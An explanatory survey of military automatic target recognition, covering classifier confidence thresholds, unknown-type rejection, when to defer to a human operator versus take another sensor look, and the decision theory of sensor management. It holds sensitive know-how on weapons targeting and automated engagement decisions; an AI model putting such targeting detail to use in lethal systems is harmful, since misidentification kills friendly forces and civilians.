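# Taking another sensor look instead of asking a human operator when target identification is uncertain

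## What can a target recogniser do when it is unsure?

Combat identification means establishing whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian, and often which type it is, before deciding to engage. Part of it is cooperative, because a friendly aircraft carries a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge. An object that doesn't answer may be a civilian without this equipment or a friend whose transponder has failed, so armed forces also identify objects from sensor data alone. A target recogniser is software that does this by assigning a detected object to a class. Engineers usually call this automatic target recognition, though the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that most such systems aid a person who remains involved in the decision.

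Sensor data are often too poor to determine an object's class. The recogniser can then pass the case to a human operator, give no label, or point a sensor at the object again. The right choice depends on why the recogniser is unsure, and understanding this requires some knowledge of how it reaches an answer.

### The sensors

The data come from several modalities, or physical kinds of sensing. Synthetic aperture radar sends pulses from many points along a flight path and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, but a tank appears as a cluster of bright reflections and a shadow, which people need training to interpret. A radar range profile is a simpler, single line of data showing how strongly the object reflects at each distance from the radar. It doesn't show the object's width, but the radar can usually produce it sooner because, as *JointHRRP-Net* (2026)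 notes, a profile avoids the long collection time that a radar image needs.

Visible-light cameras record reflected light and infrared cameras record heat. Both give pictures that a person can read, but paint can break up a vehicle's outline in visible light, and much of a parked vehicle may be hard to see in infrared because it is at the same temperature as the ground behind it. Sonar does the equivalent job under water using sound. Interception receivers pick up radio and radar signals that the object itself transmits. These signals can reveal a lot about the object, but the receivers are useless against a crew that keeps its transmitters off.

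Radar and laser sensors are active, meaning they emit energy and measure what comes back. Cameras and interception receivers are passive and only receive. Sonar can be either. An active sensor can examine a dark and silent object, but an opponent with the right receiver may notice the emission.

### From sensor data to class scores

A typical recogniser works in two stages. The first quickly scans the data for possible targets and cuts out a small piece around each one. In the second, a classifier compares each piece with stored data on known targets. In *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, Dougherty (2005) described this data as a large database of how each target appears from different angles, in different configurations and against different backgrounds. He wrote that performance depends directly on how complete the database is.

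*Bayesian multiple-look updating applied to the SHARP ATR system*, by Ressler, Williams and colleagues, describes how SHARP, a US Air Force programme, recognises ground vehicles from the air by their range profiles. The tracker first estimates the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar sees the vehicle. The software then retrieves the stored profiles within five degrees of that angle, adjusts the scale and offset of each to fit the new measurement as closely as possible, and computes the remaining average squared error. The best-fitting profile in each class determines that class's match score. The last step converts match scores into "confidences", usually probabilities, which puts results from different looks and different sensors on a common scale. Repeated looks by the same radar can be combined without this conversion. SHARP's original method averaged the raw errors across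 looks, and its results also improved as looks were added. Probabilities make it easier to add another kind of sensor, provided that its output has been converted too.

Many newer recognisers use neural networks, which learn from labelled images instead of using an explicit file of templates. They also output a list with one score per class, often scaled to add up to one. If the scores are read as probabilities, they represent the system's current belief about the object, but this reading depends on assumptions. The textbook chapter warns that one common assumption is that every class was equally likely before the sensor looked. If the classes are tank, truck and troop carrier, each starts with a probability of one third, regardless of how common each vehicle is in the area.

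*A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System* (Turnbaugh, 2009) gives an example with eight scores, one for each target type: 0.48, 0.42, four of 0.02 and two of 0.01. Suppose the leading class is the 2S1, a Soviet-designed self-propelled howitzer operated by the enemy, and the runner-up is the M109, its American counterpart, operated by a friendly army. The recogniser has narrowed eight types down to two, but the most important question, whether the vehicle is enemy or friendly, is still open.

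### Thresholds and non-declarations

If the software is forced to decide, it names the class with the highest score, so it labels this vehicle an enemy howitzer on a margin of 0.06. The usual protection is a confidence threshold. The recogniser commits to a class, which is called a declaration, only if the class reaches a minimum score, and otherwise it returns a non-declaration. Turnbaugh credits Chow with the standard rule, which withholds the label if the highest class probability is below a threshold T. With T at 0.7, the recogniser doesn't label this vehicle.

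Turnbaugh prefers to use the gap between the two best scores, reasoning that the difficulty lies in telling two classes apart. The recogniser withholds a label if the gap is smaller than a chosen percentage of the whole range of scores. Here the range is 0.48 − 0.01 = 0.47 and the gap is 0.06. At 10% the required gap is 0.047 and the recogniser declares a 2S1, but at 20% the required gap is 0.094 and it makes no declaration. The vehicle and the data are the same in both cases, so whether the recogniser counts as unsure depends partly on the percentage someone chooses.

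The choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion* (Mindrup, 2005) describes the extremes of always declaring "hostile", which misses no enemy but kills the most friends, and never declaring it, which spares every friend but lets every enemy through. Mindrup's recogniser can output hostile, friend or non-declared, and it gives no label when the score falls within a window around the boundary. It penalises non-declarations as well as errors. Without some such penalty, the best policy would be to declare nothing, which would avoid every error but identify no targets. *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005) addresses the same problem by limiting how often the recogniser may reject.

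A declaration can also be partial. Recognisers often arrange their classes as a tree, and the textbook chapter gives the example of a system that can declare a tank to be a T-72 but cannot name the version. For the howitzer, the two leading scores add up to 0.90. If they are sound probabilities, "self-propelled howitzer" is well above a threshold of 0.7, but neither score is high enough on its own to declare whose howitzer it is.

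### Types that are not in the library

All this assumes that the vehicle is one of the eight types on file. Turnbaugh separates a non-declaration, where the object resembles at least one known type but the software cannot tell which it is, from an out-of-library object, whose type the recogniser was never trained on. The second problem is worse because the scores may not reveal it. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains that the usual confidence score ranks the known labels against one another and does not guarantee that the object is any of them. A farm vehicle that looks a little like a 2S1 and nothing like the other seven types can therefore score very high.

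*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Thirty types had training images at the downward viewing angle used in the test; the other ten had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network labelled 89.5% of the test images of those ten types as one of the thirty. It did well on the thirty themselves, so it would have seemed competent to a user at that angle. Shaya describes the result as confident misidentification, which goes slightly beyond the experiment. The experiment counted labels from a network that had no "unknown" output, so it is clearer evidence of which labels the network chose than of how confident it was in them.

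Adding an "unknown" output helps, up to a point. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, measured how strongly a network's last internal layer responds to an image. Their system rejects the object if the response is below a threshold, and otherwise names the best class. They tested it with "confusers", vehicles that are not on the list of wanted targets. An average of 25 networks, trained on simulated radar images plus 250 real ones, named 92% of the wanted targets correctly when there were no confusers. With confusers included and rejection switched on, overall accuracy was 74%.

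Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (2026) is a non-military study that classifies single pixels in images taken in many narrow colour bands. At a threshold of 0.4, its classifier assigned almost every unknown pixel to a known class, while at 0.8 it rejected pixels that did belong to known classes. The best settings lay between 0.5 and 0.7 and shifted with the amount of labelled data. The same trade-off applies to radar, but there is no reason to expect the same values to work there.

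### Three rates

Ressler and colleagues define three rates that keep these errors apart:

- the probability of declaration, the share of objects of known types that receive any label from the library, right or wrong;
- the probability of correct identification, the share of objects of known types that receive the right label;
- the probability of false alarm, the share of objects of unknown types that receive a label from the library.

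Suppose a test contains 100 vehicles of known types and 40 of unknown types. The recogniser labels 80 of the 100, 72 of them correctly, and puts a library name on 10 of the 40. The rates are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.25. Authors define the second rate differently. The textbook chapter divides correct labels by the number of objects labelled, which would give 0.90 instead of 0.72, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a figure for correct identification. "False alarm" is also ambiguous, because in work on detection it usually means a false detection per square kilometre.

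Dougherty's study reported that the radar-image recognisers of 2005, when set to detect 90% of targets, identified a target's type correctly 85% of the time. They also mislabelled half of the non-target vehicles as targets, and 90% of those that were about the size of a target. At a stricter setting that detected only half the targets, they identified the type correctly 95% of the time, and the mislabelling rate fell to 10%.

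Even when a recogniser has good rates, how far to trust a particular label depends on what else is in the area. In an area with 10 vehicles of known types and 1,000 civilian vehicles that resemble the test's unknowns, the recogniser from the worked example would produce about 7 correct labels and 250 false ones.

### Ask, hold back or look again

The howitzer still has no label. SHARP decides what to do in such cases from the highest confidence score. If that score is high enough, the software declares the vehicle's class. If it is below a set minimum, the software rejects the vehicle as unknown. Otherwise, the software stores the scores and requests another look. The howitzer's best score of 0.48 would probably fall in this middle range. The process does not involve a human operator, but a designer can add one at any point where it ends.

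Operator deferral means passing an uncertain case to a person for a decision. The operator may know things that no sensor measures, such as where the friendly artillery is today, but may see less than the software did. In an example from the textbook chapter, the recogniser receives finely graded images at 120 frames per second while the person watches coarser video at 30. Shaya suggests a deferral rule that ignores the recogniser's scores. The viewing angle is always known, so the system can compute how far it is from the nearest library image of each candidate type and send the case to an analyst when the distance is large.

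Holding back means leaving the object unlabelled and taking no action based on the data so far. Rejection, by contrast, is a finding that the object is none of the types on file. Holding back does no harm if the howitzer is an M109, but if it is a 2S1, its crew remains free to fire.

The recogniser's remaining option is to take another look. A look is one measurement of an object by one sensor from one position, and a new look can differ from the previous one in several ways.

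The simplest option is to look again with the same sensor, either later or from a new angle. Waiting may help if dust clears or the vehicle leaves a tree line. A new angle changes the data. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) shows three range profiles of one ship, taken from nearby aspect angles, with noticeably different peaks and dips.

The recogniser can also get a sharper view of the same kind, for example with a longer lens or a finer radar mode. Often one sensor cues another for this, directing it to an object the first has detected. Dougherty describes a wide, coarse sensor that raises the alert and a narrow, fine one that confirms it, on the same aircraft or on different ones. The first sensor needs to send little more than a location, so a low-bandwidth data link is enough.

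The system can also switch to a different modality, for instance from radar to infrared. What fools one sensor often doesn't fool another; a sheet-metal decoy may reflect radar like a howitzer but have no warm engine. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives this as the reason for its *fusion based target recognition systems* project, which aims to identify more real targets and raise fewer false alarms from decoys. Dougherty expected the same benefit but noted in 2005 that nobody had quantified it, and that aligning images from different sensors was a serious difficulty. Hero and Cochran's *Sensor management* (2011) surveys the field of that name, which studies how to choose among such options based on earlier measurements.

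### Why look again at all

Taking another sensor look is appealing largely because few people are available to judge doubtful targets. Dougherty's panel found that the sensors then in service could easily produce more images than analysts could examine. The air force was using only a small fraction of what its Global Hawk surveillance drone could collect, because nobody could have gone through the rest. Recognisers working from a single radar look at one-metre resolution raised up to a hundred times too many false alarms to screen the drone's full output. Pilots could not easily take on doubtful cases either, because they had little time, small displays and limited bandwidth. Those findings are two decades old, but consulting an operator still depends on a communications link. An aircraft that has lost that link can still use its own sensors to look at the target again.

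A further look takes time. Dougherty's study models a single aircraft that must stop searching whenever it checks a detection. If it searches 4,000 square kilometres an hour and meets one false detection per 100 square kilometres, each hour of searching produces 40 false detections. Checking them at two minutes each adds 80 minutes and cuts the effective search rate to about 1,700 square kilometres an hour. Looking again also increases the chance that an opponent detects or attacks the aircraft. A second radar pass emits more signals that an opponent could detect. A camera emits nothing, but getting a closer view with one may require flying within range of whatever is guarding the howitzer.

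## Where do armed forces already look again before they identify?

Armed forces routinely take a second look before identifying an object. One sensor, usually with a wide view or a long range, finds the object, and a different or sharper one then examines it. Air defence, counter-drone defence, mine hunting and surveillance all work roughly this way, but they differ in how long the second look takes and whether a person or a machine orders it.

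### Air combat

An air defence radar shows an aircraft as a track, a record of its position and movement. The first attempt to identify it is usually a coded electronic query to its transponder. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) describes the version that air traffic controllers use, in which a second antenna sits on top of the radar and points the same way. The transponder replies with the aircraft's identity and altitude, which the controller sees next to the track. Military identification friend or foe (IFF) works on the same principle but adds encrypted modes that only friendly forces can answer.

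A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply proves little, because civilian aircraft will not answer, nor will a friend whose transponder has failed, holds the wrong code or has no line of sight to the antenna. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, a report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the newer encrypted mode as a way to identify friendly platforms that carry the transponder. ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System* (2002), a manual for all the US services, gave fallbacks for conditions that hinder the previous encrypted mode across a whole theatre, including heavier use of data links, revised rules of engagement and set procedures for friendly aircraft returning to base.

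If the query gets no answer, the next source is often the aircraft's radar echo. A recogniser can use the echo's range profile or the pattern that turning engine blades leave in it. Receivers may also pick up signals from the aircraft's own radar and match them to a type. These methods can identify the aircraft's type without establishing its allegiance. Poland and Russia, for example, have both flown the MiG-29.

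The last step is to see the aircraft, either through a camera with a long lens or by sending a fighter close enough for the pilot to look. Time and risk determine this order more than any rule does. A query takes a moment at long range, while a visual check may require minutes of flying towards an aircraft that could shoot. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017), in *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, list all these methods and tell commanders to use whichever are available to reach the highest confidence they can.

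The same doctrine separates the authority to send a fighter towards an aircraft from the authority to fire at it. A human commander can therefore order an interception to get a closer look, while someone else decides whether to engage.

Armed forces sometimes identify an aircraft without looking again. The Joint Chiefs describe procedural identification, in which a force may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the airspace rules and nobody has positively identified it. Some systems, including Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, can also assign an identity with no person involved. The Joint Chiefs accept that this saves time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to mistaken identification and friendly fire. They also accept that during a mass attack a commander may have to act on weaker identification, because waiting could let a missile through.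 A later section covers accidents in which such checks failed.

### Combining the evidence

The query, the radar echo and the visual check may each be inconclusive, and they may disagree. NATO's standard method for merging their results is the identification data combining process. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe the 2000 draft of the standard and a prototype they adapted to a German air defence control centre.

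The process first turns each sensor's output into a list of likelihoods. The list gives the probability of that output under each possibility the sensor can distinguish. The software multiplies the lists and combines the result with prior probabilities, which describe what is likely to be flying in the area. This gives a probability for each allegiance, such as own, enemy or non-aligned.

In this simplified example with invented numbers, an aircraft does not answer an encrypted query, and a radar recogniser then reports that it is a type of fighter the enemy flies.

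| Allegiance | Before any evidence | Chance of no reply | Belief after no reply | Chance of this radar report | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Enemy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The first belief for "own" is 0.50 times 0.05, or 0.025, divided by the total for all three rows, 0.525. After the silence, the aircraft is more likely to be neutral than hostile, but the radar report makes hostile the most likely explanation.

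The process turns the probability into a decision with a loss table, which assigns a military loss to each possible decision under each possible truth. Suppose calling the aircraft hostile has a loss of 100 if it is not an enemy and 0 if it is. Leaving it unknown has a loss of 20 if it is an enemy and 2 otherwise. After the silence alone, the expected loss is about 62 for "hostile" and about 9 for "unknown", so the software recommends "unknown". After the radar report, the figures are about 7 and 19, and it recommends "hostile". In peacetime, a commander might raise the loss for wrongly calling an aircraft hostile to 1,000. The expected loss for "hostile" then rises to 66, and the software again recommends "unknown", although the evidence is the same.

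Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent given the target's true identity. Stroscher and Schneider call this kind of assumption "often justifiable". A later edition of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009, since replaced) lists in its contents a chapter on options for fusing sources that depend on one another.

The German prototype ran on simulated and live data. Stroscher and Schneider found that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, and that only long testing could set the parameters. They judged that imprecise prior probabilities caused no problem where the sensors were well understood, but they give no error rates, so it is unclear how far that holds. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* extends the approach to ships and ground vehicles, and Butler, Baker and colleagues used it in a prototype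 for the US Navy that updates its identification of an aircraft as evidence arrives.

As Stroscher and Schneider describe it, the process weighs the evidence it has received and recommends an identity, but it doesn't choose the next measurement. If the sources conflict, it can detect this and alert the operator, which amounts to operator deferral. A person then decides whether to send a fighter for a closer look.

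### Counter-drone defence

A small drone and a large bird can look alike on radar, so a common arrangement is to find the object with radar or radio detection and identify it with a camera. C-UAS Hub's *JIATF 401 publishes guide on counter drone sensors and privacy protections* reports that radio detectors can determine a drone's type and location from the physical characteristics of its signal, without reading the content. A drone that flies a programmed route or trails a fibre-optic cable sends no control signal by radio, so a missing signal is as ambiguous here as in air combat.

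The camera needs a cue because its view is narrow. A view 2 degrees across, for example, covers a strip about 70 metres wide at a range of 2 kilometres. If the radar's bearing is wrong by 1 degree, the drone is at the edge of the picture. With 640 pixels across the strip, a drone 35 centimetres wide covers about three of them, which may be enough to notice it but not to identify it. Zooming in to half a degree gives about 13 pixels, but the picture is then only 17 metres wide. In practice, a "second look" is therefore a short series of looks in which the camera has to find the drone in the wider view and centre it before zooming in.

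In what engineers call "slew to cue", the control software turns the camera toward a radar track, either as soon as the radar reports it or after an operator selects it. Automatic turning saves seconds when one object approaches. When twenty approach and there is only one camera, the operator or the software has to set the order in which the camera views them.

Public accounts of the newest equipment do little to settle which method crews use, and the hardware alone doesn't show that a machine controls the second look. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* pictures a US Northern Command experiment at Eglin Air Force Base in September 2025 and covers a 90-page handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (2026), which coordinates counter-drone work across the US government. The article describes the handbook as orientation more than doctrine, so the handbook is unlikely to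 contain a binding rule on who turns the camera.

### Mine hunting

Naval mine hunting makes the second look a separate stage. A ship or an underwater vehicle first searches an area with sonar and detects objects on the seabed. Analysts or a recogniser then classify each object as mine-like or not, mainly from its shape and acoustic shadow. Rocks and oil drums can also look mine-like, so before the crew treats an object as identified, they have to find it again and examine it closely with a finer sonar or a camera, or send a diver to inspect it.

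Finding the object again, which navies call reacquisition, can be difficult. Satellite navigation signals don't penetrate water, so a vehicle's estimate of its own position drifts during a dive and the object's recorded position may be metres off. In murky water a camera works only within a few metres. The second vehicle therefore searches a small area around the recorded position with sonar before it uses the camera.

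People have traditionally ordered these return visits. After the vehicle comes back, analysts go through the recordings, and planners write a second mission for the contacts that remain doubtful. This can take hours, but a mine on the seabed, unlike an aircraft, usually stays where it is. Researchers have tested vehicles with onboard recognition software that can shorten the process by turning back to a doubtful contact during the same dive. The software then triggers the return visit, within an area and time limit that people set beforehand.

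### Surveillance

Over land, a wide-area sensor usually cues a narrow one, and physics favours using radar first and a camera second. Kahler and Blasch, in *Predicted Radar/Optical Feature Fusion Gains For Target Identification*, point out that a camera's resolution depends on range, while a synthetic aperture radar's does not. The camera they model has a 2.25-degree field of view across 640 pixels. At 10 kilometres each pixel covers about 0.6 metres, so a vehicle 6.6 metres long spans 11 pixels. At 3 kilometres it spans 36. The radar can therefore work from a distance, but the camera has to move closer or use a longer lens to capture more detail.

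Satellites cue other sensors across much larger areas. The Joint Chiefs list this cueing among the services space systems provide for missile defence, along with launch warnings and predicted impact areas.

Who orders the narrow look depends on how far apart the two sensors are in the chain of command. When both are on one aircraft, the crew can point the camera themselves. Coordination between aircraft has been much slower. *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management* (Newman and DeSena, 2013) describes US surveillance planning as a mainly manual process on a 24-hour cycle, with improvised procedures for urgent needs in between. Different organisations ran different sensors and didn't systematically work together, so a radar aircraft could find a doubtful vehicle while the nearest suitable camera was following a plan from the day before.

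### Attempts to automate the choice

The idea of using a first result to decide whether to look again is older than radar. Hero and Cochran trace it to industrial quality control in 1929, when Dodge and Romig proposed inspecting one sample of goods and deciding from the result whether to draw another. By the 1960s, some radars adjusted their transmissions in response to earlier echoes, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A sustained research literature on sensor management appeared only in the mid-1990s.

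An early effort was the US Air Force project Sensor Management for Fighter Applications, which ran from 1993 to 2004. Musick and Malhotra (2006) recall in *Sensor Management for Fighter Applications* that sensors in the early 1990s mostly followed fixed schedules. Designers who tried to adapt them wrote collections of rules, which could fail badly if a situation differed slightly from the one they had in mind. The project instead computed how much each possible measurement was expected to change the system's belief and chose the one with the largest expected change. The next section covers the mathematics of that choice.

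The project tested this method against "alert/confirm", a practice already in operational use that gives extra looks to any place where the first look detected something. The simulated task was to find one faint, stationary target among many cells with a poor sensor, which detected the target 69% of the time and reported a target in an empty cell 31% of the time. At that rate, 100 empty cells produce about 31 false alerts, and about 10 of those remain after one independent confirming look. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the new method made considerably fewer errors than alert/confirm for the same number of looks, and it came close to a rule that is provably optimal for this task. Both methods involve looking again, so the gain came from choosing better where to look. The test only measured finding a target, and a system that does this well may still confuse a tank with a truck.

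Other parts of the project did deal with recognition. Musick and Malhotra first tried reinforcement learning, in which software learns what to do from repeated trials, and concluded that it could not handle problems of realistic size. They then used a method that groups related features to decide which of many objects a sensor should examine first. In simulation, it recognised the important objects nearly 100 times as fast as random search. Random search is a weak baseline, so the result shows that the order matters a great deal, but not that this method finds the best one.

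Computing time was the main obstacle. A successor project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reduced it with better numerical methods. In simulation, a managed sensor taking 24 looks per time step located moving targets as accurately as an unmanaged one taking about 312. This result again concerns position, not identity. On an ordinary computer of the time, the software could follow about 40 targets in real time, but only about 10 if it also had to choose the looks.

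A series of projects at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory from 2001 to 2012 applied similar ideas to whole groups of aircraft and satellites. In the design that Newman and DeSena describe, software merges the incoming data into one picture, estimates what is still uncertain, sends new commands to the aircraft and sensors, and repeats the cycle. It also keeps entries for places where no sensor has looked recently, and raises the probability that something is there as time passes. The software can therefore weigh a second look at a known vehicle against a first look somewhere else, which fixed rules such as alert/confirm do not do.

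The laboratory demonstrated this in simulations of Baghdad and the Kabul region. The software ordered the looks, and the operator was meant to manage the activity as a whole. In 2009 and 2010, the US Air Force also sponsored a decision aid based on the work. Neither effort gave the software control of a real fleet, and Newman and DeSena note that the automated tools then in use mostly handled a single platform or sensor system.

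Hero and Cochran's 2011 survey helps explain why identification lagged behind tracking. A sensor manager needs a number for how good each possible measurement would be. The expected error in position is an obvious choice for tracking, but the right number for identification changes with what is already known. In their example, a chemical sensor's best measurement for deciding whether a substance is explosive may be a poor one for deciding which explosive it is. The survey leaves out systems with a person in the loop, so it offers little help in deciding when the software should ask an operator instead.

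Some recent work focuses on merging data. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes a system called MAGIC that combines visible, infrared, radar and hyperspectral images to identify targets in real time. AFRL explains how the results are merged, but not who decides which image to take next.

The F-35 fighter is the clearest case in front-line service of a machine ordering the next look. In older two-seat fighters, a crew member in the back seat combined the sensors' results in his head, a skill that took hundreds of hours to learn, according to Skaff (2013), an engineer at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), also from Lockheed Martin, describes the software that replaced this. About once a second, the software ranks every track, checks whether its position and identity are accurate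 and complete enough, and lists what is missing. A scheduler then picks a sensor mode to fill the most important gaps, while reserving some effort for searching empty sky. When one sensor detects something, the software directs all the others along the same line of sight, according to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion*.

Lemons and colleagues write that the pilot can program a rule for what the sensors must find, and with what confidence, before the software declares an identity. The software decides how to meet that standard. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works for identification. Lemons and colleagues cite a ratio of 20 simulated kills to one loss in a 2017 exercise, but stealth, tactics and data links all contributed to that result, and they don't publish how often the aircraft identifies a target correctly.

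## How does a system decide whether another look is worth its cost?

NATO's combining process recommends the decision with the lowest expected loss on the evidence it already has. A system that can look again can also put off the decision and take another measurement. Decision theory puts this option on the same scale as the others. Looking again makes sense if it is expected to reduce the loss from a wrong decision by more than the loss the look itself adds.

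Suppose the software estimates a 0.80 probability that an object is hostile. In arbitrary units, engaging an object that isn't hostile costs 100, treating a hostile object as harmless costs 20, and correct decisions cost nothing. The system can take another look, which reports "hostile" or "not hostile" and is right 90% of the time whether or not the object is hostile.

### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule gives the belief after a look:

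P(hostile | report) = P(report | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(report)

The look correctly reports "hostile" with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and falsely reports it with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. A "hostile" report therefore has probability 0.74 and raises the belief that the target is hostile to 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973. A "not hostile" report has probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 and lowers that belief to 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308.

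The same calculation is shorter in odds. A belief of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. A "hostile" report is nine times as likely from a hostile object as from any other, so its likelihood ratio is nine. The report multiplies the odds by nine, to 36 to 1, while a "not hostile" report divides them by nine. One report of each kind therefore leaves the belief unchanged.

### The value of a look

If the system decides now, engaging has an expected cost of 0.20 × 100 = 20 and holding fire has an expected cost of 0.80 × 20 = 16, so holding fire is better. Engaging becomes the better choice only when the belief that the object is hostile exceeds 100 / 120, or about 0.833.

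If the system looks first, it can choose differently after each report:

| Report | Probability | Belief that it is hostile | Cost of engaging | Cost of holding fire | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | 0.74 | 0.973 | 2.7 | 19.5 | Engage |
| "Not hostile" | 0.26 | 0.308 | 69.2 | 6.2 | Hold fire |

The expected cost after the look is 0.74 × 2.7 + 0.26 × 6.2, or 3.6. The expected cost of deciding now is 16, so the value of the look is 16 − 3.6 = 12.4. The basic rule is to look again only if this value exceeds the look's cost, so the system would take a look that costs 5 but not one that costs 13.

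*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the idea to work in business decision analysis by Schlaifer in 1959 and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* (2015) applies the same formula to asking people what they see, and counts the mental effort of answering as part of the cost.

A perfect look would remove the whole expected cost of 16, so no sensor can be worth more than that here. The online textbook ArtInt says that the value of information is never negative, because the system can always ignore the result, and that it is zero if no result would change the best decision. This is true on average, but a particular look can still be wrong and lead to a worse decision.

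In the example, the 90% look has no value if the belief is below 0.357, because even a "hostile" report would leave it under the break-even point of 0.833. It also has no value above 0.978, because engaging would still be the better choice even after a "not hostile" report. Its value is greatest, at 13.3, when the belief is at the break-even point. *An analysis on metric-driven multi-target sensor management* (2021) found a similar pattern for a sensor checking whether a target exists at all. In one of its cases, a measurement brought no benefit once the probability of a target passed 0.77, because the software would report a target whether or not the sensor detected one.

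### When to stop looking

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a stopping rule for two hypotheses, the sequential probability ratio test. After each look, the software multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the looks so far and compares the product with a lower threshold, A, and an upper threshold, B. It declares the object hostile if the product is at or above B, and not hostile if it is at or below A. If the product is between the thresholds, in the "continue" region, the system takes another look.

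The thresholds limit the error rates. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that the test wrongly declares at most 1/B of non-hostile objects hostile and wrongly clears at most a share A of hostile ones. If B is 100, at most 1% of non-hostile objects are declared hostile, however many looks the test takes. A threshold meant for a single check doesn't give this guarantee when it is applied after every look. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), which tests rules that either declare a class or return "keep sensing", points out that each extra check gives the software another chance to cross the boundary by luck.

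Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs no more looks on average than any other test with equal or lower error rates, whether the object is hostile or not. The MIT notes describe the result as unexpectedly strong, since one might have expected that another test could take fewer looks at one kind of object by taking more at the other.

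If each look is right 90% of the time and the thresholds are 1/81 and 81, the software stops when one kind of report leads the other by two. Two looks agree 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. If they disagree, they cancel and the test starts again. The test therefore takes 2 / 0.82 = 2.4 looks on average and is wrong in 0.01 / 0.82 = 1.2% of cases. A majority vote over a fixed number of looks would need five to get the error rate that low.

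Wald's thresholds can come from the error rates a commander will accept, or from costs. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, derived the cost-based solution for a choice among several actions, with explicit formulas for two actions and a fixed price per observation. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* works through the same kind of case as the example, in which every observation has the same cost and the same error rate for both classes. For the object at 0.80, the best rule depends on the price of a look:

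| Cost of one look | Best rule | Average number of looks | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stop when one kind of report leads by three | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Stop when one kind of report leads by two | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | Take one look, then decide | 1 | 8.6 |
| 13 | Decide now | 0 | 16 |

These totals include the cost of the looks. The cost of earlier looks doesn't affect whether the next one is worthwhile, because the system can't recover it.

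The basic rule can stop too early when it is applied to one look at a time. Suppose each look costs 1. If the first report is "hostile", a second look is worth only 0.5. If the first report is "not hostile", a second look is worth nothing, because a "hostile" report would only return the belief to 0.80, still below the break-even point. The rule therefore stops after one look in both cases, for a total expected cost of 4.6. Continuing until one kind of report leads the other by two lowers that cost to 2.9. A look whose value exceeds its cost is always worth taking, but one that fails this test may still be worth taking as part of a series, so some sensor managers plan several looks ahead.

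### Choosing looks by information gain

A designer may not know the costs of errors, or may need one measure for several tasks. Many sensor managers therefore choose looks by expected information gain, the amount by which a look is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

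Entropy is 1 bit when the two classes are equally likely and 0 when the class is certain. At a belief of 0.80, it is 0.72 bits. It falls to 0.18 after a "hostile" report but rises to 0.89 after a "not hostile" report, because the belief drops to 0.308, which is closer to an even split. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each report, is 0.36 bits, so the expected gain is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits.

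This measure is useful because it applies to almost anything a sensor can measure. Musick and Malhotra used it to balance searching for new targets against tracking and identifying known ones. Hero and Cochran describe it as a proxy that fits any one task less closely but is simpler and more robust when the sensor model is somewhat wrong.

However, entropy counts all uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects the decision. Suppose there is a second object with a belief of 0.308, and the system can look at only one of the two. A look at the second object has an expected gain of 0.46 bits, against 0.36 for the first, so a system that maximises information gain chooses the second. That look would move the belief to either 0.80 or 0.047, and holding fire is the better choice at both. The system would gain information without changing its decision, and would miss a look at the first object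 worth 12.4. Similarly, if a recogniser is evenly split between two variants of an enemy tank, telling them apart gains a full bit but doesn't change the decision, because the tank is hostile either way.

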